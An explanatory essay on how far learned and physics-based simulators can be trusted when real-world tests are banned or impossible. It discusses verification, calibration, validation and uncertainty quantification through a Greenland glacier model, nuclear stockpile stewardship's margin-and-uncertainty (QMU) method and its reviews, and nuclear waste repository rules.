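# Trusting learned simulators when real-world tests are banned or impossible

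## What can be checked when the real test is not available

A simulator is a computer model that predicts how a physical system will behave, such as how a bridge will carry a load or how air will flow over a wing. Engineers usually learn how far to trust a simulator by building the real system and comparing its measured behaviour, called the ground truth, with the prediction. If a simulator has matched the ground truth many times, they have some reason to trust its next prediction.

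For some systems, nobody can compare a simulator's predictions with a real test, because a law or policy forbids the test, the result would take centuries to arrive, or the prediction concerns conditions that have not occurred yet. People tend to want a simulator most in these cases, since anyone who can run the experiment cheaply will often just run it. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) quotes the engineer Leonard Schwer as saying that the original reason for developing a model was to make predictions "where no experimental data could, or would, be obtained". Machine learning has made the lack of test data a bigger problem, because a growing number of simulators now learn their behaviour from data instead of taking it from written equations.

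### Three predictions that nobody can check

Nuclear weapons are the best-documented case. By its own count, the United States carried out 1,054 explosive tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). A 1992 law temporarily halted underground testing, and the country has observed a moratorium ever since. In 1993, President Clinton and Congress told the Department of Energy to find a way to maintain confidence in the arsenal without explosive tests. The resulting programme, stockpile stewardship, assesses the weapons using computer models, records of old tests and experiments that produce no nuclear yield. According to the US National Academies, the directors of the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) give the Secretary of Energy their written opinion each year on whether the weapons remain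 safe and reliable and whether testing needs to resume.

According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, the moratorium ended the only kind of test that reproduces everything that happens in a nuclear explosion. The archive of past tests is also less useful than its size suggests, because most of the thousand or so tests looked at broad indicators of performance and only a few were designed to collect data on uncertainties. Much of the science therefore has to be extrapolated from other phenomena.

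The moratorium is less certain to last than it was. President Trump suggested in October and November 2025 that the United States might test again, and in December the Congressional Research Service could not tell what change of policy, if any, would follow. The treaty banning all nuclear explosions opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force. In May 2026, non-governmental organisations warned in the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* that nobody could take the worldwide halt for granted.

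Long-range climate predictions can't be tested yet because the conditions they describe haven't occurred. Ice lost from Greenland and Antarctica accounts for a large part of sea-level rise, and planners want to know how much more to expect by 2100. New measurements arrive every year, but they describe current conditions, and Jakeman and colleagues warn that a model trained only on recent data may perform poorly once conditions change.

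A repository for radioactive waste is the most extreme of the three, because nobody now alive will see its predicted 10,000-year performance confirmed. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Containment requirements* (2006), the builders of a disposal site must show a "reasonable expectation" that, over that period, the chance that releases exceed a set limit is below one in 10, and the chance that they exceed ten times that limit is below one in 1,000. The agency concedes in the same rule that proof of future performance is "not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word".

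### Physics-based, learned, and mixtures of the two

How much anyone can check depends partly on how the simulator was built. A physics-based simulator starts from written equations, usually laws such as the conservation of mass and energy, which a program solves approximately at a finite set of points and in finite time steps. A learned simulator starts from examples of inputs paired with outputs, and an optimisation routine adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs come close to those in the examples. Jakeman and colleagues call the physics-based approach deductive and the learned approach inductive, and add that relationships learned inductively need not be causal.

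The source of a learned simulator's training examples matters a good deal. Some learned simulators train on observations, as certain weather models do on decades of past weather. These models have learned from the real world, but only under the conditions that somebody measured. Others, called surrogates, train on the output of a slower physics-based simulator. People use surrogates because they are faster, but a surrogate learns the original simulator's behavior, including its mistakes.

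Hybrids put learned parts inside a physics-based program, and He, Perego and colleagues (2023), in *A Hybrid Deep Neural Operator/Finite Element Method for Ice-Sheet Modeling*, built one for ice. They wanted to forecast how much mass Humboldt Glacier, one of the largest in Greenland, will lose. The thickness of the ice, $H$, follows a bookkeeping equation:

$$\partial_t H + \nabla\cdot(\bar{\mathbf{u}}H) = f_H$$

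Here $\bar{\mathbf{u}}$ is the velocity of the ice averaged over its depth, and $f_H$ is snowfall minus melting. The ice at a given spot thickens when more flows in than out, or when more snow falls than melts.

Solving this equation takes little computation, but finding the velocity takes a lot. The velocity depends on the thickness and on the friction between the ice and its bed, and a conventional program must solve a difficult set of flow equations to find it at every time step, which may be as short as a week in a simulation that covers a century. He and colleagues ran such a program to generate examples, then trained a neural network to predict velocity directly from thickness and friction. They kept the conventional solver for the thickness equation. At each step, the solver passes the current thickness and friction to the network, receives a velocity, and updates the thickness.

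The network's velocities differed from the conventional program's by 0.4%. Over 100 simulated years, the hybrid's ice thickness drifted from the program's by about 2%, and the hybrid ran ten times faster. These differences are small, but they measure how closely the hybrid matches the program that trained it, not how closely it matches a real glacier. If the conventional program made Humboldt Glacier flow a fifth too fast, the hybrid would also make it flow about a fifth too fast, and their velocities would still differ by only 0.4%.

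### Verification: does the program solve its equations?

The vocabulary for these checks comes from computational science, and many later writers use the definitions in the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012). Verification means finding out how accurately a program solves its equations.

Code verification relies on problems with known answers. Few realistic problems have known answers, so modellers construct problems that do. For example, the equation $-u''(x) = f(x)$ describes, among other things, the sag $u$ of a string under a load $f$. A modeller can choose the answer first, say $u = \sin x$, and substitute it into the equation to find that the load must be $f = \sin x$. When the program is given that load, any difference between its output and $\sin x$ is the program's own error. This error should shrink at a rate known from theory as the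 grid gets finer. If it shrinks more slowly, the program may have a bug. The National Academies committee cautions that passing many such tests cannot prove a complex code free of mistakes, because nobody can devise a problem for every combination of options.

Solution verification deals with the realistic run, for which nobody knows the exact answer. The usual method is to refine the grid and watch how the output settles. Suppose, to invent an example, that a program puts the peak temperature in some part at 104 degrees on a coarse grid, at 101 when the spacing between points is halved, and at 100.25 when it is halved again. The output changed by 3 and then by 0.75, so each halving makes the change four times smaller. If that pattern continues, all the later changes together come to

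$$0.75\left(\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{16}+\tfrac{1}{64}+\cdots\right)=\frac{0.75}{3}=0.25$$

and the equations' exact answer lies near 100 degrees. The modeller now knows roughly how much error the grid contributes, without ever having seen the exact answer. The estimate holds for that one output only. A grid fine enough for the average stress in a beam may be much too coarse for the maximum stress, and for this reason the committee wants modellers to name the quantities they care about before they check anything.

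Verification needs no measurement of the real system, so a ban on testing does not prevent it, but it can still go undone. The National Academies' 2009 report *Use of the QMU Methodology* reviewed the weapons laboratories' framework for comparing a safety margin with the uncertainty in it, called the quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). It found that the laboratories did not in practice estimate the errors that come from the grid, and that even the largest computers of the day could not run the best models on a grid fine enough for the answers to stop changing. Computers are much more powerful now, but the problem still matters. When nobody has measured the numerical error, a mismatch between simulation and experiment may look like a fault in the physics when it comes from the grid, or the other way round.

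Researchers disagree about how to apply these checks to learned simulators, which often have no theoretical rate of convergence to test against.

### Calibration, and the data kept apart

A verified program may still solve the wrong equations, or the right ones with the wrong inputs. Calibration deals with the inputs. For example, nobody can directly measure the friction under a glacier, so modellers infer it by adjusting the friction in the model until the computed surface velocity matches the velocity observed from above. In a learned simulator, calibration is easy to confuse with training, which sets the network's internal numbers from examples. Calibration comes afterwards, keeps those numbers fixed, and searches for the inputs (here a map of friction) that reproduce a particular glacier's surface velocity.

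Jakeman and colleagues recommend a Bayesian search. The modeller starts with a range of plausible friction maps and weighs each by how well it reproduces the observations, given their noise. This produces many weighted maps, where a simple fit would give one. As a shortcut, He and colleagues drew friction from a convenient statistical distribution, with settings chosen to give reasonable results. They said that validating those settings in depth was outside the scope of their study. This seems fair enough for a paper about speeding up a computation.

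Agreement after calibration is weak evidence, because the modeller adjusted the inputs to produce it. Too much friction in the model can compensate for ice that is not stiff enough, so the velocities match even though both inputs are wrong. Validation therefore uses data that were not used for calibration. The National Research Council treats it as an assessment of whether the real quantity falls within some tolerance of the prediction. The intended use of the model sets the tolerance, so the same model can pass for one use and fail for another. People from machine learning sometimes take "validation" to mean testing on held-out examples from the same pool as the training set. Jakeman and colleagues distinguish that test, which shows whether a model has learned its pool, from validation, which assesses whether the model is good enough for a stated purpose.

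When modellers cannot test the whole system, they test parts of it. The 2012 committee describes a hierarchy that runs from simple problems involving a single effect, through subsystems, to the complete system. Data become scarcer and more expensive at higher levels. In stockpile stewardship, modellers run tests at the lower levels and use archived data from old tests for the complete system.

A permitted experiment can sometimes stand in for a banned one. On 30 September 2026 the US agency in charge of the nuclear weapons programme set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). The agency will use the data to validate the models it uses to detect secret nuclear tests abroad, particularly explosions muffled to hide them from seismic instruments. The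 data come from a real blast, but validating the models this way also requires an argument that a chemical blast resembles a nuclear one in the respects that matter to the model, and the experiment alone cannot fully support that argument.

Few people who work on the problem think better simulation could remove the need for measurement. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a roadmap for laboratories where AI systems plan and run experiments, calls validation the harder of the two problems and a simulation "a poor substitute for an experiment".

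### How the data thin out on the way to 2100

Jakeman and colleagues illustrate all of these stages with one glacier, in an example loosely based on work by He and colleagues. They present no results from it. The conditions and the quantity to predict differ from stage to stage.

| Stage | What the model predicts | What there is to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | The full state of a simplified ice sheet | Exact solutions and shared benchmark problems |
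| Calibration | Surface velocity of Humboldt Glacier in a steady state | Measured surface velocities |
| Validation | How fast the grounding line has moved in the last decade | About ten years of observations |
| Forecast | Change in the glacier's mass in 2100 | Nothing, until 2100 |

The grounding line is where ice resting on the bed begins to float. Its movement is a sensible validation target because it responds to a changing climate and was not used in calibration.

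Going down the table, the processes grow more complicated and the supporting data shrink. For verification, the modeller can make up any number of problems with exact answers, but at the last stage there are no data at all. The quantity being predicted also changes, from velocity to the speed of a boundary to total mass, and the 2012 committee warns that a model can be excellent for one quantity and poor for another. If a model has got grounding-line movement right for ten years, that is decent evidence about the next ten. It is much weaker evidence about a glacier that has spent decades in warmer air and water, and a modeller who relies on it has to argue that no process which barely mattered in the last decade will matter in 2100. That argument is strong for conservation of mass, which will still hold in 2100. The hybrid model still solves the equation for it, since He and colleagues replaced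 only the velocity equations, which take the most computation. The argument is weaker for friction, which nobody has measured even today.

### How far off might the prediction be?

Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far off a prediction may be and what causes the error. In any simulator, the program solves its equations inexactly, its inputs and coefficients are imperfectly known, and the equations leave things out. Learned simulators have further error from training on a finite set of examples and from an optimisation routine that may settle on a mediocre fit.

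Uncertainty in the inputs can be estimated by drawing a plausible set of inputs at random, running the model, recording the output, and repeating until the outputs trace out a spread. He and colleagues note that conventional ice models need too much computation for this many runs, so earlier studies had drastically reduced the number of uncertain inputs for computational rather than physical reasons. A tenfold speed-up allows ten times as many runs in the same time. Rare outcomes need the most runs. If the probability of a violation were exactly at the waste rule's one-in-1,000 limit, plain random sampling would produce an average of one violation per 1,000 runs, and a stable estimate would need many thousands of runs.

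The spread across a model's runs reflects only the uncertainties that the modellers included. Jakeman and colleagues suggest, as an example, that users of a sea-level forecast might accept it if its precision is within 1% of the mean. A model could meet that standard and still be badly wrong if all its runs left out the same process.

The uncertainties that are included are of two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty comes from real variation between cases, such as the small differences between one manufactured device and the next. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The 2009 committee used two scenarios, which it called contrived, to show why the two kinds must be kept separate.

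In Scenario A, the designers know the relevant constants of nature very well, but the factory works to loose tolerances. Analysis and testing show that 90% of the devices will work. In Scenario B, the factory is so exact that the devices are practically identical, so either they all work or none does. The properties of the materials are uncertain, and 90% of their realistic values lead to success. The chance that one particular device works is therefore 90% in both scenarios.

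Now suppose the user has two devices and needs at least one of them to work. In Scenario A they fail independently, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - 0.1\times 0.1 = 0.99$$

In Scenario B the second device is a copy of the first, so either both work or both fail. The chance that at least one works stays at 90%, even with a hundred devices. The committee reported the difference between the scenarios using the "probability of frequency", a concept borrowed from risk assessment of nuclear power plants and similar systems. In Scenario A, the frequency of success is almost certainly 0.9. In Scenario B, there is a 90% probability that the frequency is 1 and a 10% probability that it is 0. The person deciding how many devices to keep needs to know which scenario applies, and "90% reliable" alone does not distinguish them.

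Losing the real test does the most harm when the uncertainty is epistemic, as in Scenario B. One test there would show whether all the devices work or none do, and spares don't help because if one device fails, the spares will too. In Scenario A, a single success is almost no evidence that the next device will work, but the user can protect against failure by keeping spares.

Missing physics is an especially difficult kind of epistemic uncertainty. Model error is the gap between a model and reality that remains when the inputs are right and the program solves its equations exactly. The 2009 committee said that comparison with experiment is the only way to measure this error, and the only connection between a simulation and reality. Even after comparing a model with one set of experiments, a modeller has no clear method for estimating how large the error will be in an experiment nobody has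 done, or even for judging how similar the new experiment is to the old ones.

In the simplest problems, a prediction is safe as long as it stays inside the tested range, the conditions for which measurements exist. But the 2012 committee observes that a complex simulator has so many inputs, and so few experiments to cover them, that virtually any new case falls outside the region the experiments enclose. Even inside that region, a prediction is secure only if the output varies smoothly from one experiment to the next. The 2009 committee concluded that such assessments depend heavily on expert judgement.

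People disagree about what should support that judgement. The weapons laboratories compare a system's margin, the distance between its expected performance and the point at which it fails, with the uncertainty about that margin. Sceptics hold that nobody can validate a model of an untested system. Veterans of the testing years trust the tests and the people who ran them. Jakeman and colleagues are among those who would hold learned simulators to the rules developed for physics-based ones. Others, with weather forecasting in mind, would judge a learned simulator by how often its forecasts come true.

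## The laboratories' case: compare the margin with the uncertainty

People at the weapons laboratories argue that their simulators don't need to predict exactly what an untested weapon would do, and they don't claim that the simulators can. A system works as long as each critical quantity stays on the right side of the point where the system would fail. A prediction can therefore be wrong and still lead to the right decision, if the error is clearly smaller than the distance to that point. Engineers reason the same way when they build a beam to carry several times its expected load.

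*National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (Goodwin and Juzaitis, 2006) gave the argument its official form. Bruce Goodwin and Raymond Juzaitis, senior managers of weapons work at Livermore and Los Alamos, wrote the paper in 2003, and Livermore issued it in 2006. They proposed a "confidence ratio", the margin divided by the uncertainty, for every characteristic that a weapon's performance depends on, and they wanted each ratio to be significantly greater than one. GAO noticed that they did not say how much greater.

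### Why the method appeared in 2001

Explosive tests had trained designers as well as checking their designs. Those designers were starting to retire, and their successors would have to defend their judgements without any tests of their own to cite.

The laboratories had plenty of research under way but no agreed way to get from it to a verdict on a weapon. Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, reviewed the method for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. They recalled that many outsiders had regarded the laboratories' early work without tests as a "giant sandbox", with no clear connection to the condition of any particular weapon. In 1997 an advisory committee at Livermore found the individual projects outstanding but the strategy incoherent. In 1999 the Department of Energy sorted the research into 18 programmes,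 which organised it better but did not establish which uncertainty to work on first. As late as 2002, advisers to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within the department that runs the weapons programme, called the process for certifying weapons ill defined and unevenly applied.

Los Alamos and Livermore had begun work on a common method the year before. It appealed to managers because it set priorities. If the ratio of margin to uncertainty is too small, a laboratory can either widen the margin or reduce the uncertainty, and if the ratio is comfortable, it can spend the money elsewhere. Eardley and colleagues found that the laboratories were already using the method this way. For most of the possible failures the laboratories had studied, the margin was large compared with the uncertainty. The ratio for one component was too small, so the designers changed the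 component and accepted a slightly smaller ratio somewhere else.

### The spark and the cliff

The JASON panel explained the method with a petrol engine. Let $x$ be the energy of the spark in a cylinder and $R$ the energy that the fuel releases when it burns. The usual way to estimate the uncertainty in $R$ is to multiply the uncertainty in $x$ by the slope of the curve that connects them:

$$\delta R \approx \frac{\partial R}{\partial x}\,\delta x$$

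When the spark is strong, this slope is almost zero, because a slightly weaker spark burns the same amount of fuel. The formula then gives an uncertainty in $R$ of almost zero, and an engineer who trusted it would wrongly conclude that the spark hardly matters. A weak enough spark does not ignite the fuel, and the output falls from its full value to nothing over a narrow range of $x$. The panel called this range a cliff, and it cannot be detected from the slope at the normal operating point.

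QMU deals with the problem by measuring how far the system is from failure. The engineer first chooses the smallest acceptable output. The spark energy that just produces it is the threshold, $x_{\mathrm{th}}$. Ignition is a performance gate, a stage the system either passes or fails. Once the fuel is burning, the strength of the spark makes almost no difference to what follows, so anyone studying the next stage only needs to know that the cylinder fired.

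An engine has many such gates, including valves opening and closing, plugs firing, and gears meshing. For a weapon, Goodwin and Juzaitis wanted a group of experts to draw up a "watch list" of credible failures, then estimate a margin and an uncertainty for each.

Let $x_0$ be the spark energy when the ignition works as designed, and let $U$ be the shortfall that the manufacturer will tolerate. The panel defined the margin as

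$$M = x_0 - U - x_{\mathrm{th}}$$

The panel gave no figures for the spark, so here are some invented ones in arbitrary units. If the expected spark is 30, the threshold is 15 and $U$ is 5, then

$$M = 30 - 5 - 15 = 10, \qquad \frac{M}{U} = 2$$

The National Academies committee that studied QMU in 2009 did not subtract $U$ when it calculated the margin. By its definition $M$ is $30 - 15 = 15$, and the same engine scores 3. The committee's ratio is always exactly one higher than JASON's, so a JASON ratio of zero is a committee ratio of one, and both definitions put the boundary in the same place. A reader who sees "M/U = 2" in a document still has to find out which definition it uses.

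The committee also divided $U$ into two parts, because the threshold is uncertain too. If a lean fuel mixture can raise the threshold by as much as 3, then in the worst case a spark of 25 exceeds a threshold of 18 by 7. The margin is still 15, but the total uncertainty is $5 + 3 = 8$, so the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.9. Adding the two parts is the cautious choice. If the two errors are independent, the customary rule is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 5.8 and a ratio of about 2.6 for the same engine.

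The margin and the uncertainty are also hard to change separately. Suppose an engineer fits a more powerful, untested coil. The expected spark rises to 40, but it could now be off by 15. By the committee's definition, with the threshold still 15, the margin grows to 25 but the ratio falls from 3 to about 1.7. Eardley and colleagues warned the laboratories about this, since a change that widens a margin may take a design further from what anyone has tested.

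The arithmetic is the same whether the 30 and the 15 come from a neural network or from a program that solves written equations. With a network, the hard part would be defending $U$. If its training data contained no failed ignitions, its users would have little to base $U$ on near the threshold.

### What a ratio of 2 is worth

The JASON panel said the required ratio depends on what $U$ means. If the spark can never stray by more than 5, it is never weaker than 25 and the engine always fires. In that case, any margin above zero is enough.

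If 5 is the standard deviation of a normal distribution, the threshold lies three standard deviations below the expected spark. The chance that a spark clears it is then about 99.87%, so about one spark in 740 fails. A four-cylinder engine at 3,000 revolutions a minute fires 6,000 times a minute, and about eight of those sparks would fail. The panel thought this level of assurance was probably too low for a car engine, and noted that a helicopter needs much greater reliability than a car.

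The panel's third case is the Lorentzian distribution. Its curve has a central peak like the normal curve's, but its tails fall away so slowly that it has no standard deviation. Its width is usually measured by the half-width, the distance from the peak at which the curve has dropped to half its height. With a half-width of 5, the chance that the spark falls below the threshold is

$$P(x<15) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{15}{5} \approx 0.10$$

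About one spark in ten fails in this engine, even though its score is 2. Raising its reliability to 99.87% would require an expected spark of nearly 1,200. The panel therefore wanted a ratio much greater than one wherever the tails might be long.

The panel explained a long tail as the chance that something is "broken". Most plugs give sparks close to 30, but now and then one is cracked. A tester who fires a few hundred sparks will see this quickly, but one limited to three probably won't. Under the Lorentzian distribution, the chance that all three sparks land within 15 of the expected value is still about one half, and the tester would then see no reason to worry.

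### Old tests as evidence

The laboratories are much closer to the tester with three trials. Eardley and colleagues judged that the archive of underground tests was too small and not varied enough for statistics about any particular function of any particular weapon, and that this would remain true even if testing resumed. Sandia is better off because it is responsible for many parts that it can test separately and in large numbers, though not in the conditions of a nuclear explosion.

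Modellers also use the archive to calibrate their programs against selected old tests, and then compare the programs with test data to estimate the remaining error. Goodwin and Juzaitis acknowledged that, in the testing years, the programs often contained multipliers added to make the answers match, and worked best for modest interpolation between tests. The two managers hoped that better physics and faster computers would let modellers rely less on the multipliers and extrapolate with more confidence.

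The old tests support the expected value much better than the position of the cliff, because they were mostly tests of designs that people expected to work. According to the National Research Council's *Overview*, the opening chapter of the 2009 study, the laboratories only rarely ran tests at the thresholds. The position of the cliff therefore depends more heavily on simulation, and the JASON panel pointed out that simulations themselves begin to break down near a cliff. When a program's output starts to vary chaotically as its inputs change, some of the scientists who briefed the panel take it as a sign that a cliff is near. The panel also said that the archive was "far from empty" on the subject of cliffs. Simulations are therefore not the only evidence for where a cliff lies, but in the engine example the 15 still deserves more suspicion than the 30.

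The archive also limits how far the laboratories can move from the designs in it. NNSA wanted to use QMU to certify a new replacement warhead without testing it. In the *Summary* of the same study, the National Research Council committee accepted that this was possible in principle if the new design was sufficiently "close" to tested ones and the method matured. But the committee also recommended that the laboratories find ways to measure closeness, which suggests that no accepted measure existed. Congress had meanwhile refused to fund the warhead for 2008.

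### How the ratios reach the President

QMU is one part of the yearly assessment. The National Research Council's *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, another chapter of the 2009 study, describes the steps. The team responsible for a weapon analyses it, then colleagues review the analysis, as does a "red team" that includes people from the other laboratories and from outside. The laboratory's director approves the result and presents it to the Secretary of Energy. Separately, an advisory group that includes retired weapon designers reviews the laboratories' work for US Strategic Command, whose commander reports to the Secretary of Defense. The two secretaries then write to the President about the state of the stockpile and whether it needs nuclear testing.

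In the 2007 assessment the laboratories used QMU to calculate ranges of uncertainty, where they had earlier relied mainly on expert judgement. They applied it explicitly to only one performance measure for each warhead, the one they assumed was most important. That summer a Sandia representative told the committee that the laboratory was "one percent QMU-ized". The committee wanted margins and uncertainties for every gate that the laboratories judged critical.

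The committee reasonably thought the ratio was most useful for following one system over time. Suppose the engineers estimate $U$ at half its true size. The engine's ratio will be twice what it should be, and it will mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of reliability. But if the plugs foul and the ratio drops from 3 to 2 over five years, the decline is real whatever the true size of $U$, as long as the error in $U$ stays the same. The decline alone can help a lot in deciding when to change the plugs.

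In *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, Pilch, Trucano and Helton (2006) of Sandia proposed that laboratories refurbishing a weapon might use QMU to estimate the difference in performance between the old version and the new one, and rely on the older test evidence for absolute performance. An error that affects both versions equally then largely cancels out.

### What the reviewers concluded

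Outside reviewers liked QMU from the start but kept finding it incomplete. In 2005 the JASON panel called it "highly promising" and also "unfinished". Its members had met managers who saw QMU as a way of organising research, scientists who thought it was a form of statistics, and other scientists who thought it was not. Some senior designers feared that younger colleagues would study simulations instead of the old tests. The panel agreed with the managers that QMU is a management tool, and asked the two laboratories to write an authoritative definition. The panel's chair later told GAO that QMU had not been mature enough for the panel to assess its reliability or usefulness.

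In 2006 GAO called QMU a positive step and a "daunting research challenge" that the laboratories might not complete in the time the ageing stockpile allowed. GAO was more critical of how the work was managed. NNSA had told Congress that the development of QMU was 10% complete at the end of 2004 and would be 100% complete in 2010. When the auditors asked how anyone had measured this, an official said that the percentages were not very meaningful and that the budget office required them. NNSA replied that the laboratories had already put QMU to effective use and that GAO had given them too little credit. GAO revised its report to acknowledge more of that use but kept its recommendations.

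In 2009 the National Academies committee called QMU "a sound and valuable framework" and wanted the laboratories to use it more. It also concluded that one or a few ratios or probability distributions cannot provide all the information an assessment needs. Pilch and colleagues, who worked at the laboratories, had already made this point. They insisted that QMU was a methodology, not a number or a set of numbers, because a ratio does not show how analysts arrived at $U$. For instance, it does not show how much of $U$ is aleatory and how much is epistemic, and they wanted every analysis to keep the two separate.

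These endorsements support the method's logic and its value for organising work, but they are weaker evidence that the ratios are accurate. The committee had not seen any of the laboratories assess the competing ways to estimate uncertainty, nor any organised attempt to compare them.

### Tails, ranges and definitions

Critics told the 2009 committee that the uncertainties might have long tails, in which case no finite $U$ covers everything that could happen. The laboratories replied that they treat the possible values as bounded and choose $U$ to cover the whole range. They conceded that their estimates of $U$ are imprecise, and for that reason they require a margin much larger than $U$. If the range really is bounded, this protects against a modest error in $U$. But if the tails are Lorentzian, even a margin-to-uncertainty ratio of 10, by the committee's definition, leaves a failure rate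 of about 3%.

The JASON panel had a more practical answer. In aircraft, engineers have reduced the chance of a "broken" part to extremely low levels through conservative design, long experience and backup systems. Anyone can design conservatively, but the weapons laboratories can no longer add to their experience of the complete system. Backups help only when they fail for different reasons.

A second criticism concerns the ranges of the inputs. When modellers run a program many times to estimate the uncertainty in its output, someone has to decide which inputs to vary and how far. One proposal was to drop $M$ and $U$ and compare the full distributions that these runs produce. The committee did not think this removed the problem. In the examples it saw, modellers had treated every value within a chosen range as equally likely, and the shape and width of the output followed directly from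 that choice. If they had varied more inputs, the spread would almost certainly have been wider. If an expert decides that the engine's spark may stray by 10 instead of 5, the committee's ratio falls from 3 to 1.5 for the same engine.

The committee's deeper concern was that modellers who estimate uncertainty in this way assume, often without saying so, that an imperfect program can still accurately calculate how its output responds to its inputs. If the program leaves out a process that makes the engine sensitive to cold, varying the temperature in the program will make it look as if cold does not matter.

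The replies only partly answer this criticism. Some choices of range are harmless because the runs show that the input has little effect on the result. Pilch and colleagues advised modellers to widen the ranges beyond anything they could justify, to look for unexpected cliffs. This helps find cliffs that the program contains, but no choice of range will reveal one that it leaves out. The committee asked the laboratories to show openly how each judgement affects the result. It also concluded that no method anyone had presented was free of flaws, and that QMU would depend on expert judgement for the foreseeable future.

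The laboratories' definitions were the easiest part of their case to criticize. GAO found in 2006 that Los Alamos and Livermore calculated and combined uncertainties differently, and Livermore officials admitted that the scientific support for their way of combining them was limited. Livermore was comfortable giving a single ratio for a critical item, but Los Alamos preferred not to, partly because it feared the Defense Department would think the method more formal than it was. Sandia said it had long used its own version of QMU, while officials at the other two laboratories said Sandia did not "do" QMU at all.

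NNSA answered that Los Alamos and Livermore had a "common enough" understanding to go ahead, and that the country keeps two design laboratories precisely so that they can reach an answer by different routes. The National Research Council's *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU* accepted half of this in 2009. It regarded different methods as healthy. Los Alamos, for example, varied the inputs to its model of a given weapon. Livermore tried to build one model that explained the tests of many different designs, which also brings out errors in the model itself. Different definitions were another matter. For the 2007 assessment Los Alamos had set $U$ at two standard deviations, while Livermore and Sandia had set it at one. For the invented engine, with a spark whose standard deviation is 5, the consequences look like this:

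| What $U$ stands for | $U$ | $M/U$ if $U$ is subtracted from the margin | $M/U$ if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Two standard deviations | 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

All four scores describe the same engine, and if its sparks follow a normal distribution, 99.87% of them ignite the fuel. The committee called such differences unnecessary and confusing. By then the two design laboratories had set up a joint group to agree on common definitions, and the committee described the group's work as still in progress. This is the only objection that the laboratories could remove by agreeing with each other, and it is not a flaw in the method. Until they agree, comparing ratios from different laboratories or different years is unreliable without checking how each ratio was defined.

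### Gates that nobody has listed

A laboratory can calculate a ratio only for a failure that somebody has thought of. A high ratio for the spark doesn't help if the head gasket is about to fail. Goodwin and Juzaitis called these unknown unknowns the most daunting issue, and wrote that history gave reason to expect a major "surprise" in the stockpile every few years. Their answer was to have many people look for such problems, including outside panels and red teams with the power to do their own work and question everything the designers had done.

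The JASON panel was more impatient with appeals to unknown unknowns, which it said people can use to block anything short of a return to testing. It thought designers already understood nearly everything about the weapons, at least qualitatively. The 2009 committee was more worried, and warned that people who applied QMU blindly might overlook another way for the system to fail, or even cause such a failure while widening a margin.

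Even a complete list would leave open how likely the whole system is to work. In 2004 NNSA's own science advisers said they had seen no method, even in principle, for calculating that probability from a set of margins and uncertainties. The laboratories replied that they do not try to calculate it, and only make sure that every margin exceeds its uncertainty. If an engine had ten independent gates and passed each with a probability of 99.87%, it would run 98.7% of the time. But gates are not always independent. The panel suggested that laboratories might sometimes have to carry the details of one stage into the next, which it recognised "negates the idea of a gate".

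### How much to believe a QMU analysis

The laboratories have continued to use QMU. *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship*, an undated paper by Livermore staff, describes it as a principal means of measuring how nuclear weapons perform and as mainly an assessment by physicists. Schroeder and colleagues write in *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* that Sandia engineers have historically applied QMU mostly to problems with experimental data, and will probably combine experiments with simulation from now on.

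This shift makes it more important that the simulations can be trusted. Sandia has had a programme on this question since 1999, and Pilch and colleagues described their approach in a 2006 paper. They borrowed three questions from the risk assessment of nuclear power plants: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They added a fourth, which is how much confidence to have in the first three answers. They answer it with a scorecard called the Predictive Capability Maturity Model. It rates how faithfully a simulation represents the physics and the shape of the object, and how carefully people have verified the program and its solutions, validated the simulation against experiments, and analysed the uncertainty. The less risk the decision-maker is willing to run, the higher the simulation has to score. A crude one-dimensional model may do for a decision that can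 tolerate a lot of risk, while the strictest level calls for a three-dimensional model of the object as built, or a simpler model that its users have justified by comparison with one.

The scorecard records how much checking people have done, which is easier to establish than the size of the prediction's error. A simulation could score well on most rows and still put the cliff in the wrong place. Even so, an outsider would learn more from such a scorecard than from the ratio alone. When Schroeder and colleagues wrote, there was still no formal process for judging the credibility of a QMU analysis.

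## The sceptics' case: a model of an untested system cannot be validated

A ratio of margin to uncertainty is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate, and when nobody can test the whole system, part of that estimate has to come from a model. In the early 1990s, several earth scientists argued that no amount of checking can validate such a model, and that scientists should stop using the word "validated".

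The historian of science Naomi Oreskes, the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette and the hydrologist Kenneth Belitz were thinking mainly of buried nuclear waste when they wrote *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (1994). The US government was studying Yucca Mountain in Nevada as a repository for high-level waste, and the safety case depended on models of how groundwater might carry radioactive material away. They wrote that claims to have verified or validated a model were especially common in that work. They use "verification" more strictly than engineers do, to mean showing that a model is true. They accept checking a program against exact solutions, which they prefer to call benchmarking, but they object to the claim that a model which has passed its checks describes the real site.

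### What a match with the data proves

Their argument begins with a writer who promises to stay home and work if it rains. It rains, but a friend finds the house empty because the writer's mother has died. The promise was sincere but left out a circumstance that mattered. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that people can establish the truth of such a statement only in a closed system, where nothing outside the statement can affect the result.

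Models of natural systems are never closed in this sense, because their inputs are never fully known. A groundwater model requires values for how easily water passes through the rock at every point. Hydrologists measure this at a limited number of places, usually on a much smaller scale than the blocks of the model's grid, which can be kilometres across. Drilling more holes helps only to a limited extent, because closely spaced holes change how the rock conducts water. The measurements also depend on assumptions. For example, no instrument measures the Earth's average temperature directly, so it has to be inferred.

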